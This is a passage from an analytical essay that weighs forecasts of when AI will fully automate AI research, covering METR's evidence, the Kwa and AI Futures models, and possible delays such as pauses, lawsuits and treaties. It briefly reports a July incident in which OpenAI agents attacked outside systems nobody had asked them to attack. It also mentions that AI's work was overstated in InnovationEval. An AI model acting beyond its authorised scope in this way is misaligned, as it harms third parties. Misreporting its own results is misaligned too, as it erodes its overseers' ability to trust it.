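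METR's assessment has since persuaded some people that takeoff will be fast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and then to make so much progress in a single year that it equals the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

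Cotra calculates, by simple extrapolation, that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. The main uncertainty is whether it will compound, which a year of faster progress at one company can't settle.

In November 2026 Davidson revised his forecast substantially towards earlier full automation, because AI was already much better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He thought an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely than before, since scarce experiment compute could still limit progress later. He wrote that it "still could go either way", and was less confident in an explosion than the AI Futures Project. Even without an explosion, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

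Davidson's view that acceleration is about as likely as not is the best supported of these, because nobody has measured *r* or the need for experiment compute well enough to justify much confidence either way. The chance of a fast takeoff could differ from the chance of acceleration, though, because an *r* barely above 1 would take many years to have much effect, while a large jump at the start could make takeoff fast even if *r* were below 1. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly considered it plausible that AI progress would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

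### Slow effects outside AI research

AI could improve very quickly and still change the rest of the economy slowly. Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff" (how fast AI's abilities improve) from "impact takeoff" (how fast AI's effects grow in a particular area). Impact takeoff depends much more on whether people choose to use AI and on other obstacles.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want research on how to shorten that delay by testing drugs faster, including by computer simulation.

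Their position developed from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They called both technologies "normal" even though both transformed society. In 2026 the three authors describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every practical obstacle and with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption.

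Slow adoption of AI elsewhere in the economy is weak evidence that AI research won't be fully automated until 2045. A leading company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or other employers to change. It already has the computers, the data and staff who want to use AI, and it needs no clinical trial before trying a new training method. AI could do all AI research by 2028 even if most hospitals were still deciding in 2040 how to use it.

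Slow adoption by customers could still delay that date indirectly. AI companies would earn less and might have to buy fewer chips, which would leave their researchers with less computing power for experiments. Slow adoption would also weaken the broad economic feedback that Erdil expects.

Another reason Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will automate research soon is the "growing chasm" they see between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They cite the two research projects whose papers the human reviewers rejected. They still take the possibility of AI improving itself seriously enough to plan regular tests of this kind, using newer models each time. If agents began to pass those tests, the case for a late date for automated research would weaken, but hospitals would still need clinical trials.

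## Forecasting models that combine these parts

Computing power, software and automation affect one another. More computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more of the research, and faster research makes software more efficient. A full forecasting model therefore calculates these effects together until AI reaches a chosen milestone, instead of extending each trend separately. Since 2020, such models have given median dates from 2027 to 2050.

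### Biological anchors, Davidson's model and GATE

The oldest forecasts of this kind compared computers with brains, as Erdil's second calculation does. In 1988 Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project.

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computing power needed to train, rather than run, an AI comparable to a brain. Her forecast combined three quantities: the training compute needed with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the growth of the largest training runs. In her model, "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, arrives when the largest run meets the falling requirement. Her median arrival date was 2050.

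Cotra's calculation assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate, no matter how much of the research AI does. In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over research tasks, and each task it takes over speeds up the rest. His best guess was that an AI able to do all mental work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of it. With his settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for AI able to do all mental work.

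Epoch AI's GATE model added the rest of the economy, where the output from automation can pay for more AI. Erdil considers this feedback the main source of future acceleration, but GATE's median settings produce a date of 2034, eleven years earlier than his.

Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new data alone moved the date about ten years earlier.

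### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, is simple enough to examine in full. It has two equations. The first is the research growth equation with automation added:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × [*L*/(1−*f*)]^α × *C*^ζ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is software efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks too quickly to ever hold up the work, so people spend all their time on the remaining tasks. If AI can do half the tasks, each of the others gets twice as much human labour.

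The second equation determines how much AI can do. Kwa writes it as a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which is equivalent to

*f*/(1−*f*) = (*C* × *A*/*H*)^*v*

*C* × *A* is effective compute, and *H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent *v* measures how readily greater capability turns into automation. Kwa reports 1/*v*, so a higher number means capability turns into automation more slowly.

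| Parameter | Value or range | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year | The starting pace |
| *f* in January 2026 | 0.25–0.5 | AI makes research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive |
| 1/*v* | 1.5–4.2 | Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute |
| β | 0.3–1 | How quickly software gains get harder to find |
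| α + ζ | 0.8–1 | Doubling both labour and compute raises research effort by 74% to 100% |
| α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 | Labour's share of the returns |
| *L* | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Hiring |
| *C* | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029; growth then falls from 2 times a year in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 | Supply of computing power |

Kwa ran many simulations, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from these ranges, with extreme values rare. The median date for 99% automation was late 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

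The ranges are educated guesses that Kwa took from other models and from colleagues. The whole project took about 15 hours. David Rein, also at METR, preferred a range of 2.1 to 4.2 for 1/*v*, which would make the date later. Kwa could not test the model on past data because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

Several of Kwa's choices were deliberately cautious. In his model, AI's help with one task cannot make up for a shortage of labour on another, and the model leaves out any gain from AI with better research taste than people. Automation also rises slowly with compute, even at the middle of his range for 1/*v*. Going from 20% to 99% automation takes about 25 million times as much effective compute, compared with Davidson's 10,000 times for going from 20% to 100% of all mental work. One choice, a Cobb-Douglas formula for labour and compute, makes the date earlier because it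 puts no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve.

Because *f* never reaches 1, the model has no date for full automation in the strict sense. Removing the people at any date would set *L* to zero and stop progress. With a mid-range value of *v*, cutting the human share from 1% of tasks to 0.1% would take about 700 times as much effective compute, and cutting it to 0.01% would take another 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore accept 2032 for 99% automation and still expect full automation much later. But Kwa assumed, to be cautious, that some human work would always remain, and the model doesn't provide evidence for that assumption.

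### What would put the date in 2045

Kwa also tested how the median date changes with each parameter while the others vary over their usual ranges. Only β and 1/*v* had a large effect. Even a β of 0.9 moved the median only to 2034, and 1/*v* had to be above 3.6 to move it into 2036. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would need both strong diminishing returns and slow conversion. Labour's share had little effect because computing power and automated labour both grow quickly in the model.

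He did not report which settings give 2045, but the second equation shows roughly what that date requires. On his schedule, computing power rises about 260,000-fold between January 2026 and January 2045. Software has to supply the rest of the increase in effective compute. The table shows how much software would improve over those 19 years if AI did not reach 99% automation until the end.

| Conversion of capability into automation | *f* in January 2026 | Rise in effective compute needed | Software gain if the date is 2045 |
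|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (1/*v* = 1.5) | 50% | 1,000 times | None; computing power alone is enough by late 2034 |
| Middle (1/*v* = 2.85) | 37.5% | 2 million times | 8 times, or 12% a year |
| Slow (1/*v* = 4.2) | 25% | 24 billion times | 93,000 times, or 1.8 times a year |

In the middle row, software efficiency would have to grow no more in 19 years than it does in 15 months at Kwa's starting pace. The slow row is less extreme because, if β is 1, software efficiency can grow in the long run only as fast as research effort does, so its growth could plausibly fall from fivefold to an average of about 1.8-fold a year. A 2045 date therefore requires roughly the slowest conversion, the strongest diminishing returns and the least initial automation that Kwa allowed, all at once.

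The model gives a date as late as 2045 much more easily if computing power grows more slowly. If computing power grew by only 35% a year from January 2026, it would be 300 times as great by 2045. With middle settings, software would then have to improve 7,000-fold, or by a factor of 1.6 a year, which is believable if hiring and chip supplies both slow down. A chip shortage is therefore a better argument for a late date in this model than extreme values of β and *v*.

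Strong diminishing returns are still plausible. If α and ζ add up to 0.9, Tadepalli's central estimate of *r* corresponds to a β of about 0.84, and the estimate from computer chess corresponds to about 1.1, which is slightly above Kwa's range. The conversion is rough because those estimates treat research labour and compute differently.

Slow conversion has become harder to defend. In Kwa's model, labour uplift is 1/(1−*f*), so uplift minus one is *f*/(1−*f*). The middle of his range for January 2026 gives 0.6. METR's assessment of Anthropic implies an uplift of about 2.2 if experiment compute grew in step with labour, or about 5 if it didn't accelerate. Uplift minus one would then have risen to between 1.2 and 4 by October. Reaching 99% automation means raising it to 99, which takes 6.4 doublings from 1.2. Those doublings would have to average almost three years each to last until 2045.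 Even on the lower figure, the latest doubling, from 0.6 to 1.2, took about nine months.

Davidson also revised his view of this step more than any other. Anthropic's capability scores rose by about two years' worth of progress, and he would have expected that to produce much less extra research labour. He now considers the link from capability to labour "much stronger than I thought".

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's internal time horizon rose slowly between June and October, which suggests that better benchmark scores were not turning into automation of its own work as quickly. Most of the measured help so far has been with coding, and Kwa's curve assumes that greater capability will automate research judgement at the same rate as it automated programming. If judgement is much harder to automate, conversion could be fast up to 80% or 90% and very slow after that, and the uplift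 figures would not yet show the difference.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. It has 33 parameters by Kwa's count. It first estimates when AI will reach the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, then how long AI will take to become a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and finally how fast AI will improve after that.

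To predict when AC will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it requires. At first they inferred this from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at how long a time horizon an AC would need. They then calculated when effective compute would reach that level, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

The first of this method's two weak points is that the required time horizon is uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether AI might need a horizon of 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, or three and a half years if each takes four months.

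The forecast also depends on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the AI Futures Project expects the trend to curve upwards at some point. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take 40 months in total, after which the time horizon is infinite. If every doubling takes four months, the time horizon keeps growing but always remains finite.

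Kwa found that the parameter for this effect could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. A model known for short timelines can therefore produce a date later than Erdil's if a forecaster changes one number that nobody has measured well. With Kokotajlo's other settings, a trend that doesn't curve upwards delayed AC by only five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024 as well, the date was 2030.

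In August 2026 the forecasters added revenue and coding uplift as other ways to set the threshold. For coding uplift, they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, as it does in Kwa's model when effective compute grows at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates uplift at 2 in August and 20 at AC, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, which at his doubling time of five months puts AC in May 2028.

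The doubling time is the least certain of these inputs. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 for one model and 4 for another released about seven months later. Taken literally, these figures imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo corrected for an unusually large jump in capability between the two models, which gave about three and a half months, and then adjusted his estimate towards those of colleagues who thought progress was slower. Meanwhile, a METR study had found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

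The agreement between the three methods somewhat reassured the AI Futures Project, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he set his uplift parameters.

### From coding to research taste

In the second stage of the model, AI that can do all the coding gets better at choosing experiments. The forecasters measure this skill, called research taste, by how much a researcher learns from each experiment. They estimate that the best researcher at a leading company learns about four times as much from an experiment as the median researcher does. The AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and the AI replaces the researchers it outperforms. The company reaches SAR when the AI matches its best researcher.

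The time from AC to SAR depends on how good the AI's taste is when it reaches AC, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research when experiments still need scarce chips. If coding ability were far ahead of taste, this stage could last years.

Research taste may not be far behind. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the research taste of human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead took this as a sign that both milestones were closer than he had thought. The results don't cover the harder judgement of whether an open-ended question is worth studying.

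Better taste doesn't necessarily cause runaway progress after SAR. In the December 2025 model's median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

### How the forecasts moved

The model behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC. The December 2025 model put that milestone about five years later. Two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The earlier estimate was too high because it rested on the false assumption that software gains don't get harder to find, and because a bug exaggerated how much AI was helping. Updated parameters, slower projected growth in chips and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about a year.

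The forecasters then moved their medians earlier three times in less than a year. The table shows their medians for AC until August. In November they forecast SAR, a later milestone.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | No forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
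| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

By April, new models had kept to the faster trend in time horizon that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. The AI Futures Project explained that he did this because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so the change reflects his judgement of what the milestone requires rather than a measurement. At four months per doubling, it alone moves his forecast for AC about six months earlier.

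FutureSearch, a forecasting company with a more conservative forecast, notes that the *AI 2027* forecasters drifted towards its position during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved away from it again in early 2026.

They had some reason for that earlier drift. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, a preliminary update had raised this to about 75%, so *AI 2027* had been only slightly too fast. At 75% of its pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

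In December 2025 Kokotajlo still thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. He reasoned that companies had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning since 2024 and couldn't keep doing so once it took up most of their training compute. So far these trends have sped up instead. He had also said that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier.

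### The probability left for after 2045

Even these forecasters gave late dates a real chance. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that by 2050 there would still be no AI able to do almost everything people can. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 10% chance that AC would come after 2062, but Lifland thought that was too confident and moved the date to 2085.

By August 2026 the late tails had shrunk but were still there. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070, Halstead after January 2050, and Kokotajlo after April 2030. Lifland and Halstead therefore gave more than a 10% chance that AC would arrive after 2045. Full automation can't come before AC, so they must have given at least as high a chance that it would take until 2045 or later. Their forecasts also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow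 development, and allowing for a slowdown would make late dates more likely.

Much of that probability came from judgement. Halstead's model put the probability of AC by January 2035 at nearly 90%, and he lowered this to 80% to allow for things the model left out. One was that companies might be unable to trust AI's work. If AI's honesty and judgement improved more slowly than its technical skill, the need to check its output could keep uplift from growing. The overstated results in InnovationEval give this worry some support. Lifland worried about unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

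A calculation can't do much better than judgement for dates decades away. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, and would not confidently extend METR's trend for thirty years. The simulations run past 2050, but their results for those years depend mainly on the forecasters' assumptions.

### The November surprise

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the model its first serious test. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. This was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although other measures had recently been behind it.

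They moved their SAR forecast to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This was a large change, since in August even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts in almost all mental work before 2028, and they have called for a pause.

Their new forecast draws on several calculations:

| Method | Date for SAR |
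|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

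The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on about a year of data from Anthropic, and some rely on its staff's estimates of their own productivity. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if part of it was temporary, several of these dates would be too early for the same reason.

The February 2027 result needs particular caution. Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged and discarded every simulation that didn't reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The remaining simulations have unusual parameters that make AI's contribution grow very quickly, and it keeps growing quickly after November. If the real speed-up had a cause that the model leaves out, such as a one-time increase in experiment compute, these simulations would match the evidence by accident and give too early a date. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up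 in May, the forecast moved later.

A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model can be bad luck, a mistaken measurement or a sign that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in the model and had put the chance of a speed-up this large at 30% if the model was wrong. If METR's estimate is accurate, that forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion about its cause.

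If the model is wrong, filtering its simulations won't necessarily correct it. Past errors have gone in both directions, so a forecaster can't assume that the next will be in the same direction as the last. The *AI 2027* model overestimated AI's help with research, its replacement underestimated that help, and Davidson's model underestimated growth in both chips and algorithms. A model changed in a hurry to fit one surprising year could easily predict progress that is too fast.

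Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the evidence but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He points out that past measurements are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

That leaves room for error on the late side, but to reach 2045, a model would have to be wrong by much more than any of these has been so far. Davidson's date moved by roughly ten years as new data came in, and the AI Futures forecasters' dates moved by about five in either direction. A forecast of SAR in late 2027 would have to be off by more than seventeen years, though some of that time could pass between SAR and full automation.

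## What could interrupt or delay progress

A forecast of 2028 could be 17 years too early because its model is wrong, or because people, markets or a war stopped the work first, even if the forecast was right about the technology. Lifland and colleagues excluded such interruptions when they forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. They have called for a pause that would ideally cover the whole industry and lead to an international agreement.

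### How long an interruption has to last

In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as a median date for full automation of AI R&D. If that is the date without interruptions, two years of work remained at the end of 2026. All of that work would have to stop for 17 years to delay full automation until the end of 2045.

A partial slowdown would have to be severe and last longer. Work that takes two years at full speed would take 19 years only if research averaged about a tenth of its normal pace.

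| Interruption, starting at the end of 2026 | Full automation arrives |
|---|---|
| All work stops for two years | End of 2030 |
| Research runs at half speed until it is finished | End of 2030 |
| Research runs at a quarter of full speed for three years, then recovers | Early 2031 |
| Research runs at a quarter of full speed until it is finished | End of 2034 |
| Research runs at about a tenth of full speed until it is finished | End of 2045 |
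| All work stops for 17 years | End of 2045 |

Slowdowns matter more to forecasters who already expect a later date. If the pace halved, someone who thinks nine years of work remain would expect full automation at the end of 2044 instead of the end of 2035.

Many proposals would stop large training runs but let research continue. Suppose such a pause lasts two years, and researchers work at half speed using small experiments. They finish one year's worth of work, so the pause delays full automation by only one year, to the end of 2029. In a long pause, continued research can save at most two years, because only two years of work are left. Delaying full automation until the end of 2045 would then take a training ban of about 19 years, instead of 17 if research stopped too.

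A ban that long would get harder to enforce as algorithms improved. If software efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a training run that now needs the largest data centre, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, would need about 25 chips. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since many past gains depended on larger training runs and a growing research effort. If research effort stayed constant, the 22-fold gain by 2045 calculated earlier would mean the same run still needed about 70,000 chips, which would be much easier for inspectors to find.

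### What AI companies have agreed to

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face's. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that a slower pace was needed, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

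Under Amodei's plan, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments then seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. Amodei wrote that pacing progress does not mean halting training, and that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

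The first joint commitments came at the end of September, when six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these limits how fast a company can train models, and the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

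On November 30 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Anthropic also adopted its own limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also postponed the start of the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

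These waits would delay progress very little. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach a critical level of ability (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). With one wait per generation, the total would be 84 days if each wait lasts 14 days, or about a year and a half if each lasts 90.

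Even those totals are too high, because a company can keep using its previous model during each wait. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, a 14-day wait delays research by a little over two days.

Amodei has ruled out anything much stronger for now. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

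### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

A court could impose a much longer delay than the companies have accepted. On November 12 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices and opens with the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

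According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. The second order would directly prohibit those companies from fully automating AI research, even if their models were capable of it.

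*Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that no court had ruled on the claims by November 13 and no defendant had responded. For an injunction alone to delay full automation until 2045, it would have to survive appeals and any new federal law until the 2040s. It would also not cover other developers, including those in China.

### AI 2040: Plan A

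An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of the leading developers. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead, Greenblatt and two co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for such an agreement. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040.

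In the scenario, the two countries begin by declaring where their AI chips are and moving them into data centres that the other side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. New training runs stop while the governments negotiate, then resume under rules that require companies to share their research with one another. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI's abilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches the best human specialists, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

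TED-AI can do AI research, so even under this plan the ability needed for full automation arrives about ten years before 2045. Without the agreement, TED-AI would come two months before superintelligence, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The agreement therefore delays TED-AI by about five years and superintelligence by ten. Full automation could come later than TED-AI if the governments didn't let TED-AI do research on more capable systems. They could also extend the pause indefinitely if the safety problems remained unsolved.

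Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's writers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan wins China's agreement by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Beijing, in turn, would resist a deal that preserved a decisive American lead. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline does not limit training.

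An agreement would also have to last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. It recommends getting the benefits of a deal within a decade or two. Hidden chips are another reason to move quickly, since a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.

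The AI Futures Project also considered a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. It thinks even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. A halt from 2028 to 2038 would leave seven years before 2045, and developers would probably restart with far more chips. If the world's computing power grew by 35% a year during the halt, they would have 20 times as much. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the increase could be tenfold or even a hundredfold, which would make the renewed race faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

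Plan A's remedy is to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. China would build its new ones in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. Each country would then rather destroy its chips than let the other take them. The plan depends on both governments carrying out the destruction in a crisis.

Kokotajlo also suggests smaller steps that a government could take alone, such as requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for R&D. If a company now uses 60% for R&D, this rule would cut its research computing power by two thirds. A company whose total computing power was growing fourfold a year would make up the loss in less than ten months.

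### An investment bust

If investors lost confidence in future AI income, companies would cancel chip orders, train smaller models and run fewer experiments. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, includes a new "AI winter". In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord suggests that by 2035 a bubble may have burst and removed today's overextended leaders, but gives no probability.

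A crash would leave the existing chips in place. Whitfill and colleagues model AI progress as dependent on computing power. In their model, if the leading laboratories' computing power stayed flat for three years and then resumed its earlier growth, the delay would be at most three years, from 2028 to 2031. Software progress during the bust would shorten the delay, and surviving laboratories could buy chips cheaply from bankrupt ones.

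The crash would produce a 2045 date only if decades of weak growth followed it. If the growth rate fell tenfold, as the internet's did after 2000, a laboratory's computing power would grow by about 15% a year. At that rate, AI would reach a work-year time horizon in 2045, according to the earlier calculation. But if chips kept improving by 35% a year, spending would have to fall by about 15% every year for computing power to grow that slowly. By 2045 spending would be about 95% below today's level. Internet revenue, by contrast, kept growing after its crash.

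### A war or blockade that cuts off chips

Ord thinks China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, cutting Western companies off from TSMC, their largest supplier of advanced chips. He gives no odds for this.

The leading laboratories could keep growing for a while by buying or renting chips from other users. If their holdings grew fourfold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would hold all of the world's AI chips in less than a year and a half. If chips last about five years, roughly a fifth of the world's stock would wear out each year.

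Replacing the lost production would require new factories, which take four to five years to build. If the laboratories' computing power stopped growing for five years, full automation might slip from 2028 to about 2033. Factories elsewhere and software progress would shorten the delay. It could also be shorter if governments at war gave AI developers priority for the remaining chips. The delay could be much longer if the war damaged other suppliers or new factories couldn't match TSMC's quality.

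These shocks matter only if they come before AI research is fully automated. Suppose the chance of a serious interruption is 4% a year. The chance of at least one is then 8% by the end of 2028 and 54% by the end of 2045. People who already expect slow progress therefore have more reason to expect a war or a crash to delay it further, while people who expect automation in two years can mostly ignore such shocks.

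### Conditional and overall forecasts

"SAR in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown" is a conditional forecast. It covers only the futures in which nobody slows development. An overall forecast covers every future, including those with a treaty, a court order or a war. If *p* is the chance of a long interruption, then

overall chance by a given year = (1 − *p*) × chance without an interruption + *p* × chance with one

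Suppose two forecasters agree about the technology. Both put the chance of full automation by 2029 at 50% if nothing interferes, with the later probabilities shown in the table. Both think a long interruption would delay everything by 15 years. The first reports only the forecast that assumes no interruption, while the second thinks a long interruption is 40% likely and reports an overall forecast that accounts for it.

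| Arrival by the end of | Conditional forecast | Overall, with a 20% chance of a long interruption | Overall, with a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 2034 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 2039 | 84% | 67% | 50% |
| 2044 | 90% | 82% | 74% |

The first forecaster's median is 2029 and the second's is 2039. They disagree only about politics, markets and war, so the ten-year gap doesn't mean that the second expects much harder research problems.

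Plan A gives a range of probabilities for its agreement, with 20% at the top. A 20% chance of a long interruption moves the median later by only two or three years, but it raises the chance of arrival after 2044 from 10% to 18%.

Published forecasts also differ in whether they allow for interruptions. Mowshowitz says that collective action by laboratories or governments would lengthen timelines. The AI Futures Project's dates exclude such action, while Erdil's 2045 should already include whatever chance he gave to a crash or a ban. But he based that date on slow revenue growth and the difficulty of automating remote work, and interruptions alone could hardly justify a date that late. In the example, even a forecaster certain of a 15-year interruption would have a median of 2044.

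## How forecasters defend long dates against short ones

Forecasters who expect AI research to need people until the 2040s, even without a ban or a war, have to explain why today's fast trends won't last. Some point out that people have predicted human-level AI many times and have always been too early. Others argue that experts disagree too much for anyone to rule out a late date, or they name abilities that AI still lacks. Forecasters who give early dates mostly extrapolate from recent measurements. Several people on both sides have published forecasts for years, so readers can compare their records.

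### Early predictions and stalled trends

The founders of AI were badly wrong about dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still training them a decade later.

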